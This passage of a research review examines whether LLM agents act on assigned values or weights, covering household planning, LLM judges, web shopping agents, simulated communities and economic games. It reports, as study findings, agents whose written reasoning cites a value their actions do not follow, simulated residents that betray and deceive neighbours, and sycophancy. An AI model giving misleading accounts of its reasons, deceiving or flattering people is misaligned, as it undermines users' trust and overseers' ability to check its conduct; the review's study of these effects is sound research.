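So people can tell something about ValuePlanner's values from its behaviour. This is the most reassuring result in the paper, because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. But participants didn't see trajectories from the other agents, so we don't know whether ValuePlanner's values are easier to recognise than ReAct's.

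Random orderings are also a weak baseline. Suppose most personas ranked physical security high, and most participants assumed that anyone would. Their guesses would beat random orderings even if they learned nothing from the trajectories. A stricter test would compare each guess with the personas behind the other trajectories. If guesses matched the right persona no better than the wrong ones, participants would only have been guessing what people in general care about.

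### How reliable are language models as judges of values?

Other researchers have also compared language models with human judges of values, and the results depend heavily on the task.

The closest comparison to a household trajectory comes from *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values that agents express in their actions. Three psychologists and a language-model judge scored 100 trajectories, using the same fixed checklist for each task. The psychologists didn't know which model had produced each trajectory or how the judge had scored it. The judge's score exactly matched theirs on 91.8% of the 1,080 checklist items. In 80 of the 85 cases that were not near-ties, the judge also agreed with them about which of two competing values the agent had put first.

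The most common disagreement arose when the judge gave full credit to an agent that had only partly met a criterion. Such small errors matter more when a program adds up scores over many steps, as in the ValuePlanner tests, because a longer trajectory has more chances for undeserved credit.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o and three people rated material on ten value dimensions. GPT-4o's similarity ratings agreed with the human raters' about as closely (average correlation 0.748) as the human raters' agreed with one another (0.760).

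*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of values in groups of LLM agents, reports a much less encouraging result. Two people and two language models judged 40 conversations for faithfulness and for changes in values. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.41 with the human judges, and GPT-5.2, on a high reasoning setting, reached only 0.10. The two people came from different cultural backgrounds, and Gemini agreed much better with one (0.67) than with the other (0.35).

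The difference probably comes from how much each task leaves to interpretation. A checklist breaks the judgment into small questions with fairly clear answers, but faithfulness over a whole conversation is a matter of opinion, and the two people sometimes disagreed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly argues, about language-model judges in general, that researchers disagree about what human judgment is and how to collect it, so agreement with humans can mean different things in different studies.

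On this view, ValuePlanner's value gain is the safer measure because the judge scores one step at a time against written definitions. The other measure, which infers someone's priorities from an entire evening, is closer to the conversation task. The poor result for GPT-5.2 doesn't apply directly to the different GPT-5 model that judges household actions, but it is a good reason to compare that model's inferred rankings with people's. The second human study instead compared people's rankings with the persona.

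There is also a worry that models favour their own work. ValuePlanner's planner and judge both come from OpenAI, and the evidence on whether models favour their own family is mixed:

- In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from their own family.
- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the name of the model that had written an answer removed only about 8% of the bias.
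- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 models. Eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three did neither to any great extent.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in the three model families that it tested.

Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also shows that in simple comparisons, a judge can appear to favour models from its own family when their answers are just better. Family preference is probably a minor problem for ValuePlanner. If all five agents ran on GPT-4.1, a lenient judge would have raised all their scores, which wouldn't explain why one agent gained so much more value than the rest.

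Shared assumptions are a bigger concern. A planner and a judge that learned from similar text may agree that lighting a lamp before reading is enriching, whether or not a person would care. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, who developed the Context-Value-Action architecture, describe a "self-referential bias" in such evaluations and argue that it often hides how rigid agents' behaviour is. They use records of real behaviour instead, but no such records exist for the persona of a simulated home, so the human studies are the best available check.

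### Would the agent have done the same without the weights?

Zhang and colleagues report no control run that removed the value vector, or replaced it with another persona's, and still scored the plans against the original. GPT-4.1 must have habits of its own when it plans an evening. If it tends to eat, tidy up and then read, the judge would infer roughly the same priorities for every persona. The average rank alignment would then depend on how many of the five personas happened to have priorities that fit that routine.

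The agent's behaviour changed with the vector, both between the Hedonist and the Steward and in the sweeps, so habit is very unlikely to explain everything. But we still don't know how much of the 0.80 is due to habit. The researchers could find out without running the agent again, by comparing each inferred ranking with the other four personas as well as the right one and seeing how far the score falls.

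Another doubt is whether the judge saw the weights. Zhang and colleagues say that they treat the agent as a black box and infer its values from its actions. Yet the judge's instructions for that task include the line "Ignore the explicit weight table; rely solely on observed behaviour", which suggests that the judge may have been given the table. They also let it use the agent's "internal considerations", which might include reasoning that mentions the weights.

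The judge may not have seen the answers, since the line telling it to ignore them could be a precaution or a leftover from an earlier version. If it did see them and didn't fully ignore them, all five agents' scores would be too high, which would help explain why agents with such different planning skills scored so alike. Participants in the second human study couldn't see the weights, so their better-than-chance rankings don't have this problem. But the researchers scored those rankings with a different measure, weighted ranking accuracy, so we can't compare them with the judge's 0.80.

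*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), a larger test, shows why an agent's habits matter. It tested ten vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on household scenes in which a robot has to choose between values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying, and the robot can either clean the floor or comfort her. The full collection has 8,707 scenes and 59,612 possible actions.

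Each model first picked the action it considered most appropriate. The researchers then told it to prioritise a particular value and checked whether it chose an action that served that value. The models did so 65% to 80% of the time when the value matched their original choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted with that choice. Picking at random would have succeeded about 20% of the time.

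The models failed partly because they didn't always recognise which value an action served. But even when they did, their success rate in the conflicting cases rose to only 16% to 29%. Han and colleagues then trained one of the smallest models on 70% of the scenes. Its accuracy on conflicting requests in new scenes rose from 18% to 78%, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of small models.

These models would have seemed fairly faithful if they had been tested only with values they already favoured. A household agent could seem faithful for the same reason if its personas mostly suit GPT-4.1's habits. There is good reason to expect ValuePlanner to do better, because it uses a much more capable language model than the small ones in this test and reads the state of the home as a list of facts instead of interpreting a picture. Han and colleagues also named only one value at a time, so their results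 don't show how a model handles seven weights at once.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the ValuePlanner tests, either with GPT-4.1 or with a newer, stronger model. A newer model might write a good plan at the first attempt, which would leave the Critic with less to improve and could shrink ValuePlanner's lead in value gain. The effect on rank alignment is harder to predict. A stronger model should do better if the agents' scores fell short of 1 because GPT-4.1 misread the weights, but not if the home offered too few chances to show some of the seven values.

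## Do stated values also steer agents on websites, in schedules and in simulated communities?

Stated values also change what agents do outside the simulated home. But a shopping site, a work schedule and a community short of resources differ in how much they let an agent act on a value, and sometimes the agent takes an easier option instead.

### Shopping with a single value

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested agents that use websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. They built six kinds of site, modelled on Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow, and gave the agents 14 everyday tasks, such as buying milk, booking a flight and picking a coffee shop to work from. The four agents were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator.

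The prompt assigned the agent's user either one value or one preference. The values were Universalism, Conformity, Tradition, Frugality, Convenience and Innovation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present all six as drawn from Schwartz's framework, but only the first three are among his ten values. The preferences were more concrete, such as for vegan products, luxury or local businesses. In a baseline condition, the prompt contained only the task.

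The researchers kept the 427 runs that reached the final page: 220 with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 baseline runs with neither. Four agents and 14 tasks make 56 combinations, so each agent probably tried each task only once in the baseline. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much one agent varies between attempts.

To compare trajectories, they counted pairs of consecutive actions. A run of "search, filter, select" contains the pairs (search, filter) and (filter, select). Each run becomes a list of counts, one per possible pair, and the similarity of runs x and y is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

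similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the runs contain the same pairs in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. If a second run differs from the first only by an extra scroll ("search, filter, scroll, select"), it has three pairs and shares one with the first, so the similarity is 1/(√2 × √3), or about 0.41.

Runs with the same value or preference had an average similarity of 0.17, compared with 0.08 for runs with different ones. Both figures are low, partly because the measure is sensitive to small detours, but the difference suggests that the persona affected how agents moved through a site. It doesn't show that the agents' choices fit the persona, because the measure ignores what a filter was for. A frugal shopper who filters for low prices and a luxury shopper who filters for high ones can have identical trajectories.

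Some of the difference may also come from the tasks. The researchers compared all pairs of runs and used each persona only in tasks where it applied. If the vegan persona appeared mainly in food tasks, two vegan runs would often involve the same website, which would make them more alike regardless of the agent's values.

The final choices are more direct evidence. When the prompt included a value, agents shifted from their usual choice, often the first item on the screen, towards organic products for Universalism, discounts for Frugality and family-owned businesses for Tradition. The main results don't include an overall percentage of value-consistent choices, so it is hard to say how reliably agents did this. The criteria were also fairly generous. A shorter flight could count as evidence of Universalism because it produces fewer emissions, but a shopper who only cared about convenience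 would pick it too.

Agents with no stated value already leaned towards cheap and highly rated items. On average, the milk they chose was at the 28th percentile of prices, the headphones at the 9th and the shoes at the 42nd. These averages probably rest on four purchases or fewer per product. Still, they raise the same problem as the household tests, since an agent's existing tendency to save money can be mistaken for following Frugality.

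### When an explanation doesn't match the choice

The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues sorted it into three kinds:

- In interpretive reasoning, the agent works out what a value means on this page. One agent took Tradition to mean family-owned or long-established cafés, then searched the descriptions for signs of ownership.
- In procedural reasoning, the agent lists the steps or filters that would satisfy the request, such as searching for "discount headphones" and filtering by price.
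- In rationalisation, the agent mentions the value but then follows some general cue. For example, it invokes Universalism and clicks on a discount.

Value prompts mostly produced interpretive reasoning, while preference prompts produced more procedural reasoning. This makes sense, because an agent can apply a filter for "vegan" but not for "Tradition".

Discounts and other promotions made shortcuts more common. The researchers put badges for deals, bestsellers and popular items on six of the 14 tasks. In the value conditions, the average number of steps was much lower in tasks with badges:

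| Agent | Steps without promotions | Steps with promotions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 |

The difference for Operator could be due to chance. Task length also varied, but the effect remained when the researchers controlled for task type. These agents date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be harder to distract.

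A discount badge could even lead an agent away from frugality. Agents buying headphones for a frugal user consistently took the first item with a discount badge and called it frugal, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less.

Runs in which the agent acted on the value averaged 1.77 more steps than runs in which it didn't. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that deliberation may be a precondition for aligned behaviour, though they say this needs more research. The link looks weak. They report an effect size (η²) of 0.13, but their F-statistic of 6.53, with 2 and 424 degrees of freedom, implies only 0.03. That would mean about 3% of the variation in steps is accounted for by how well a run matched the value. Badges could also explain the link if they both shortened the search and led the agent to the wrong item.

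An explanation that mentions the value is therefore poor evidence that the agent acted on it. The prompt named the value and the researchers asked for written reasoning, so the agent was likely to mention the value whatever it did next. In one run, an agent said it would look for traditional cafés, but it filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result.

What the agent gave up is more informative than its explanation. If it passes over a large discount to buy a greener, more expensive product, the value probably affected the choice. If it buys the same item as the baseline agent, its explanation adds almost no evidence.

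### Choosing the order of a working day

Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, studied SANDMAN, an agent that imitates an office worker on a decoy computer network to keep attackers occupied. They gave it personality traits rather than values. A trait describes how someone tends to behave, while a value describes what they consider worth pursuing, so an organised person may not care much about achievement.

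The prompts used the five traits of a standard personality model: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait had a high and a low prompt, with wording such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person" followed by a few adjectives. The agent received a to-do list of work and personal activities and picked them one at a time. It had to finish the list, so it could decide only the order. Newsham and Prince repeated this for 500 schedules under each condition, including a condition with no personality.

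They measured a trait's effect by how many places each activity moved. An activity that went from sixth to second scored −4, meaning the agent had given it priority. With high conscientiousness, GPT-4o moved up email, meetings and other work, while with low conscientiousness it preferred personal time, reading and social media. It favoured meetings and calls when extraversion was high, and reading and time for reflection when it was low. These shifts are expected, but the researchers checked the direction only for these two traits and only in GPT-4o.

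They also measured how closely the agent kept to the original schedule. Without a personality, GPT-4o followed the given order for an average of 53% of the list before first deviating from it. This average fell to 18% with high conscientiousness and to almost nothing with low conscientiousness. Every trait produced a clear change, including low neuroticism, at 33%.

A model that reorders a schedule when given a personality isn't necessarily following that personality. Any description of a person might prompt it to rearrange the list, and the experiment didn't test this with an irrelevant persona, such as someone who likes the colour blue. Statistically significant differences can also be tiny. GPT-3.5 Turbo abandoned the given order almost at once even without a personality, so a trait could change little, but 41 of its 50 comparisons with the baseline were still significant because each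 drew on enough schedules (500) to detect small differences.

Newsham and Prince's method would work for values too. A designer could replace the trait with a value vector and check whether activities that serve the top-weighted value move earlier in the schedule. Their numerical results don't apply to values, though, because a trait prompt describes typical behaviour and so comes closer than a value vector to telling the model what to do.

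The rule that every activity must be done would also make it harder for a value vector to influence the schedule. Suppose answering email gains 3 on Achievement and lunch gains 4 on Hedonism. If the weights are a and h, doing both scores 3a + 4h in either order, so a weighted sum gives the agent no reason to prefer one order, whatever its persona. The weights can affect the choice only if the order changes the gains, for example because a hungry worker writes worse emails, or if the agent counts early gains more than late ones.

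### A community that has to feed itself

*Human Values Matter* gives agents much more freedom. In its main experiments, 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, each need about one unit of resources a day to survive and start with enough for roughly a week. Each day they can work in a factory, explore or do nothing. They can also send messages, give resources away, attack one another, propose merging two factories or invest in creating a new resident.

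A factory with capacity C and n workers produces C/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))) units a day, which its workers share equally. The three factories have a total capacity of 25. If the factories were equal in size and the residents were spread evenly among them, total output would be about 16.7 units a day, a third less than everyone needs. A single merged factory with all 25 workers would produce 24.9. So residents do better if they can agree on a merger, and a community that can't will probably shrink. The researchers acknowledge that scarcity makes cooperative values more important here than in a richer setting.

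They gave residents one Schwartz value at a time, in a "with" or a "without" version. In the "without" version, they told residents to reject the value and often to adopt others. Residents told to reject Power, for instance, were also told that they value "equality, fairness, and mutual respect", which is close to Universalism. The "without" version therefore doesn't correspond to a weight of zero, which would mean indifference.

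Before relying on these prompts, the researchers checked them with two questionnaires. GPT-4o's scores on one of them, on a scale from 1 to 6, include these:

| Value | No prompt | "With" prompt | "Without" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Security | 4.98 | 5.96 | 1.17 |
| Conformity | 4.82 | 5.97 | 1.14 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |

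The prompts pushed almost every score to one end of the scale or the other. GPT-4o already scored near the top on Benevolence, so the "with" prompt could hardly raise its score.

To summarise the effect, the researchers divided each change in the intended direction by the width of the scale and averaged the results. GPT-4o scored 0.48 on this questionnaire and 0.40 on the other. A score of 0.48 is close to the highest possible average, which is 0.5. For any starting score s, the largest possible rise is (6 − s)/5 and the largest possible fall is (s − 1)/5, and the average of the two is 0.5.

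A second check counted how often the other values moved in the direction that Schwartz's theory predicts, for example whether values opposed to Power fell when Power rose. Scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.51 across three models and two questionnaires. The researchers call this high, but random movements would score about 0.5. The prompts clearly controlled the target value in questionnaire answers, but this check shows no sign that the other values moved with it as they do in people.

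The simulation then showed which values mattered to the community when every resident had the same prompt:

- Rejecting Benevolence or Security led to a rapid collapse of the population.
- Emphasising Power or Stimulation kept the population low.
- Rejecting Tradition produced an early boom.
- Conformity made almost no difference in either direction.

A second model, Mistral Medium, showed similar patterns. The researchers also varied the share of residents with a given prompt in steps of 25 percentage points. The population sometimes changed abruptly between steps, which they call a tipping point. The exact location of these points is doubtful, partly because each setting had only three runs. The tipping point for rejecting Benevolence is also around 25% of residents in the main text, while the changes for Benevolence are at around 50% in the appendix.

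Strengthening a good value or weakening a bad one didn't always help a community. The researchers estimated the gap between the population at which a community tends to settle and the level below which it tends to collapse. With no value prompts, the gap was 19.0 residents. It fell to 5.4 when half the residents rejected Benevolence and to 11.2 when half rejected Power. In the logs, residents who rejected Power opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand the community.

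Residents who valued Power caused more obvious trouble. One invited a neighbour to join an attack on someone else, then attacked that neighbour instead. GPT-5 labelled such behaviour in the logs, and the Power prompt was strongly correlated with betrayal and deception (r = 0.87 for each). Benevolence was also correlated with an unwelcome behaviour, sycophancy (r = 0.79).

These behaviours are better evidence of faithfulness than the population is. A resident who deceives a neighbour to gain control is acting on a love of power, whereas the fate of the whole community also depends on the factories, the cost of living and everyone else's decisions. A community that rejects Power and slowly dies out may be following its prompts perfectly. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* reports that agents in other simulated societies don't show their assigned values in nearly half of cases, even at the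 outset.

### Weighing oneself against others

Social value orientation is another way to state what a social agent cares about. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) describes it as an angle on a graph with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and everyone else's average reward on the vertical axis. Angles above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive.

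We can turn an angle θ into a two-part value vector with weights of cos θ on the agent's own reward and sin θ on other people's. At 45° the weights are equal. At −30° they are 0.87 and −0.5, so the agent would give up one unit of its own reward to reduce other people's by two. The household personas can't be spiteful in this way because their weights are never negative.

In that study's simulated game, agents with lower angles rejected more trades and were far more likely than prosocial agents to ask for more than they offered. Those agents' orientations stayed fixed, but *Beyond Self-Interest* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASVO agents, whose orientations can change as they interact. According to the *Appendix of Beyond Self-Interest* (2026), each agent has eight desires, such as comfort, recognition and a sense of superiority. The agent estimates what the others want, imagines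 the effects of several actions and picks one that suits its desires and orientation.

Lin and colleagues conclude that changing orientations make realistic social simulations possible. But their ratings of naturalness and human-likeness come from a language model that is given each agent's personality type, and in one example in its instructions, an altruistic student who helps a classmate gets full marks. The model may therefore rate stereotypical behavior more highly. A high rating for one action also doesn't show that the agent's orientation changed at the right time or by the right amount.

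### How much the task leaves open

These experiments differ from the household tests in what they tell the agent and in what they let it decide.

| Setting | What the prompt states | What the agent can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | One value or preference | Which item to pick for a set task |
| Schedules | One personality trait | The order of a fixed list |
| Community | One value, held or rejected | Work, gifts, attacks and mergers, while short of resources |
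| Home | Weights on seven values | Which activities to do, and in what order |

A persona with a single value can't test whether an agent uses numerical weights, because there is no second weight to compare. It also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, deciding how much of one value to give up for another. Gebreegziabher and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, since shoppers often have to balance sustainability against price.

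To act on a value, an agent also needs options that serve it. Buying milk offers little room for innovation, so some agents argued that organic milk was innovative. Others treated shopping online as enough to satisfy a preference for self-service. The task partly explains these rationalisations, because the agent had to buy something and the available products hardly differed on the value in question.

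Letting agents choose among many actions doesn't guarantee a clear test of their values either. Residents of the community could do many things, but the threat of starvation gave all of them a reason to protect their resources, whatever their values, so a resident who attacked may have been motivated by a love of power or by a fear of running out.

As in the household scenes of *Robot Values*, the most informative tests are those where the stated value conflicts with what the agent tends to do by default. On the shopping site, a preference for luxury would therefore be a much better test than Frugality, which matches the agent's default behavior.

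## How closely do choices match the numerical weights?

Zhang and colleagues' household tests can show that an agent puts pleasure before tidiness, but not how much tidiness it would give up for a little more pleasure. Measuring that trade-off requires options whose consequences the researchers know exactly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used simple economic games in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play as personas with intended weights, then worked out which weights best explained the models' choices. The inferred weights usually matched the intended priorities, but often not the intended proportions.

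### Three games with known consequences

Each agent played one to five rounds with a partner that followed a fixed script, and the prompt told the agent what the script was. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10. The number had a different meaning in each game:

- In the Public Goods Game, it is the number of tokens to contribute. If each token returns 0.7 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, contributing one costs the player 0.3 tokens but leaves the two players 0.5 better off in total.
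- In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, it is the number of tokens to put towards a shared target. If the players miss the target, they may both lose part of what they kept.
- In the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, it is the effort to spend on harvesting a shared resource. Each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises, and too much harvesting can destroy the resource.

Choices also change an environmental score, which both players see but which has no monetary value. In some scenarios of the Public Goods Game, contributing harms the environment. These scenarios distinguish agents that act to help their partner from agents that act to help the environment.

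The games have the same kind of weighted sum as the household agent:

U = (m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + nE) / 10

X is the agent's total earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weight on money is m, and a is the share of that weight placed on the partner's earnings instead of the agent's own. A positive q lowers an outcome's value as the gap between the players' earnings grows, while a negative q raises it. The weight on the environment is n (for nature). The absolute values of m, q and n add up to 1, and dividing by 10 only sets the scale.

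Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas. All but one care about one or more of three goals (money, the earnings gap and the environment) and give each of their goals equal weight. The weight on money is therefore 1 if money is the persona's only goal, 1/2 if it has one other goal and 1/3 if it has two. The money can be the agent's own, the partner's or both equally. The remaining persona cares about none of these goals, so it has no target weights.

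The prompts express the weights only in words. For a persona with a weight of 1/2 on its own money and 1/2 on the environment, the prompt describes someone who cares strongly about both and will give up some of one for more of the other.

The agents ran on three mid-sized open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. For each model and persona, the researchers planned 1,400 plays of each game, with 100 scenarios played ten times each and another 400 played once each.

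### Why actions don't reveal the weights directly

An agent that contributes generously in the Public Goods Game may care about its partner, or it may just be planning ahead. If the partner copies the agent's previous choice, a token contributed now costs the agent 0.3 tokens, but the partner's extra token earns it 0.8 in the next round. A selfish agent should therefore contribute in every round but the last, unless it values a token in the next round at less than 0.375 tokens now. An agent that gives a fifth of its money weight to its partner but never looks ahead should contribute nothing, so it would look less generous than the selfish agent.

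This is a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several sets of goals usually fit the same behaviour. A wrong assumption about how the agent turns its goals into actions can also lead to wrong conclusions about the goals.

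According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), we can't infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without some assumption about how it plans, and observing it in more tasks doesn't necessarily help. To take an extreme example, an agent that always picks the best option according to its weights acts exactly like one that has the opposite weights and always picks the worst.

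Any estimate of the weights therefore depends on a theory of how the agent makes mistakes. Abels and colleagues call theirs the Preference-Behavior Model.

### A model of imperfect choice

The core of this theory is the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain. The probability of action i is:

P(i) = e^(βUᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βUⱼ)

Uᵢ is the score of action i, and the sum runs over all available actions. The precision β sets how reliably the agent picks the highest-scoring one.

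Suppose an agent can give up 4 tokens to gain 6 environmental points, and its weights are 1/2 on its own money and 1/2 on the environment. Accepting scores (3 − 2)/10, or 0.1, more than refusing. With only two actions, the rule becomes:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1β))

A perfect maximiser would always accept. The agent accepts 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 10 and 95% when β is 30.

An acceptance rate of 73% isn't enough to determine the weights, because an agent with 0.45 on money, 0.55 on the environment and a precision of about 6.7 would accept equally often. To separate the two agents, we have to vary the price. The first is equally likely to accept or refuse when the 6 points cost 6 tokens, and the second when they cost about 7.3. The price at this balance point gives the ratio of the weights, and the precision determines how quickly acceptance falls as the price rises.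 This is why the researchers needed so many scenarios and repeated some of them.

The Preference-Behavior Model also allows for four other habits:

- **Discounting:** the agent counts later rounds for less than the current one. With a discount factor of 0.5, a gain in the next round counts half and a gain two rounds away counts a quarter.
- **Short-sighted planning:** on some share of its decisions (ω), the agent ignores later rounds completely.
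- **Repetition:** the agent tends to repeat its previous action, or to avoid it. A repetition bias of 1 multiplies the odds of the previous action by about 2.7.
- **Lapses:** on some share of its decisions (ε), the agent picks any of the 11 actions at random.

Lapses differ from low precision in how they respond to the stakes. An imprecise agent rarely makes a mistake that costs it a lot, while an agent that lapses makes cheap and expensive mistakes alike. The full rule combines all of these:

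P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_ahead + ωP_now] + ε/11

P_ahead is the probability of the action when the agent considers later rounds, with discounting, and P_now is the probability when it considers only the current round. Both include precision and repetition. The rule only describes the pattern of a language model's choices and doesn't imply that the model does these calculations.

The researchers then searched for combinations of weights and habits that would have made the observed choices likely. If a combination gives an observed choice a probability of 0.3, that choice multiplies the combination's likelihood by 0.3. They started by treating all sets of weights as equally plausible, but favoured explanations in which the agent plans ahead and makes few mistakes. This produced a range of plausible values for each weight, and the estimates below are averages of the medians of these ranges.

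### The right priorities in the wrong proportions

Across all the personas with targets, the correlation between intended and inferred weights was 0.92 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.89 in the Public Goods Game and 0.87 in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma. It was 0.83 in a set of fifteen one-shot tests, mostly adapted from economics and psychology. In these tests, the agent made single decisions, such as how to split tokens with another person or how much to give up for an environmental cause.

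| Weight | Intended | Inferred from games | Inferred from one-shot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (q) | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| | −1/2 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Money (m) | 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| | 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| | 1/2 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |

In the games, agents followed the extreme personas closely, but the match was less clear for intermediate weights. Intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced almost the same average. Agents meant to have a moderate liking for inequality showed only about half the intended amount.

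High correlations can hide this kind of compression. Suppose an agent matched money weights of 0 and 1 exactly but treated both 1/3 and 1/2 as 0.48. Its correlation on money would still be 0.97 over the study's 23 targets.

Intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 both mean that the persona values money as much as each of its other goals, so it should trade one token for one unit of any of them. The only difference is whether it has three goals or two, counting money. With two goals, the average money weight was 0.484, which implies a rate close to one for one. With three, it was 0.471, and if the other two goals shared the rest equally, a unit of either would be worth only about 0.56 tokens. Adding the third goal seems to have mainly reduced the weight on the second, and hardly changed the weight on money. These averages cover personas with quite different goals, so they don't describe any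 one agent.

Every goal on a persona's list has the same weight, apart from the split of money between the two players. No persona, for example, weights the environment twice as heavily as money overall. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would follow uneven weights such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which household value vectors usually have.

The match also varied by setting. The persona that cares only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. Its average was 0.985 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.945 in the one-shot tests and 0.879 in the Public Goods Game, but only 0.423 in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma. Abels and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise because agents translate their instructions into choices differently in each game, some games distinguish the weights poorly, or the Preference-Behavior Model fits some games badly. The prompt's wording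 might also contribute, since it describes harvesting as effort on a community resource, which could sound like helping the resource rather than using it up.

The language model that followed the weights most closely differed between the games and the one-shot tests. Gemma had the highest correlation in the games (0.923) but the lowest in the one-shot tests (0.789). Muse had the lowest correlation in the games (0.849).

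### What happens when the targets are numbers

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used finer numerical targets. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height and floor area. The training data contained 50 choices per person but not the weights. The weights inferred from the models' new choices correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

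Models can evidently pick up detailed preferences from examples. But even here, the correlation can't show how well they learned the sizes of the weights. If targets were spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that learned only whether each attribute was good or bad, and treated all five as equally important, would have a correlation of about 0.87. Errors in estimating the weights also lower the correlation, so the models may have done better than it suggests. Comparing inferred with intended weights at small intervals along the scale would be more informative than a single correlation.

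Inferring an agent's weights from its choices is more reliable than asking for them. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, the weights that models reported correlated with those inferred from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute that a model named as decisive matched the one inferred from its behaviour in 61% of cases.

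### Are the departures more than noise?

The weights that Abels and colleagues inferred might differ from the intended ones only because the estimates are imprecise. To check, they divided each game's scenarios into four groups, fitted the Preference-Behavior Model to three of them and predicted the choices in the fourth, then repeated this for the other groups. They kept all plays of a scenario in the same group, so they always tested the model on scenarios they had not used to fit it.

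They compared these predictions with those of a version that kept the weights at their intended values but still fitted precision, discounting and the other habits to the agent's choices. The version with fitted weights predicted new choices better in all three games and on every measure, identifying the agent's actual choice more often and giving it a higher probability. If the departures from the intended weights were only noise, the fitted weights should have predicted no better than the intended ones, and probably worse.

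Including the habits in the model also helped. A version with fitted weights but almost perfect planning and choice did worse than the full model, so some choices that look like odd preferences are probably imperfect decisions.

This is good evidence that the departures follow a pattern, but it doesn't prove that the agent actually holds the inferred weights. If an agent misread a game's rules in the same way every time, the fitted weights could reflect that mistake and still predict its choices in new scenarios.

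### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues also used the weights and habits they had fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect maximiser that had the intended weights. The transferred model usually predicted the exact choice at least as often as the maximiser did. It did slightly worse only for Qwen's choices in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, and for Muse's choices in the Public Goods Game when the weights and habits had been fitted in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma.

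The Collective-Risk Dilemma gave the best predictions of the other two games. The researchers suggest this is because it resembles both. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the Public Goods Game, but can prevent a shared loss, as in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma.

A perfect maximiser is an easy baseline to beat because it doesn't allow for the mistakes real agents make. Some of the transferred model's advantage may therefore come from the habits rather than the weights. The researchers also compared the weights alone, which is a more direct test. The weights inferred in one game usually predicted those inferred in another about as well as the intended weights did. For inequality, they generally predicted better, which suggests that agents repeated some of their departures from the instructions across games.

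The one-shot tests predicted behavior in the games less well, especially for money and the environment. Without a persona, all three models divided the money weight about equally between themselves and the other person in the one-shot tests. In the games, they gave almost all of it to themselves and also put much less weight on the environment. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because in the last round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan for, all three models still earned more for themselves than their one-shot choices predicted.

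The outcomes may also have meant different things to the agents. In the one-shot tests, environmental tokens went to a non-profit or towards retiring emission permits, while the games used abstract points. An agent could reasonably care more about the tokens than about the points.

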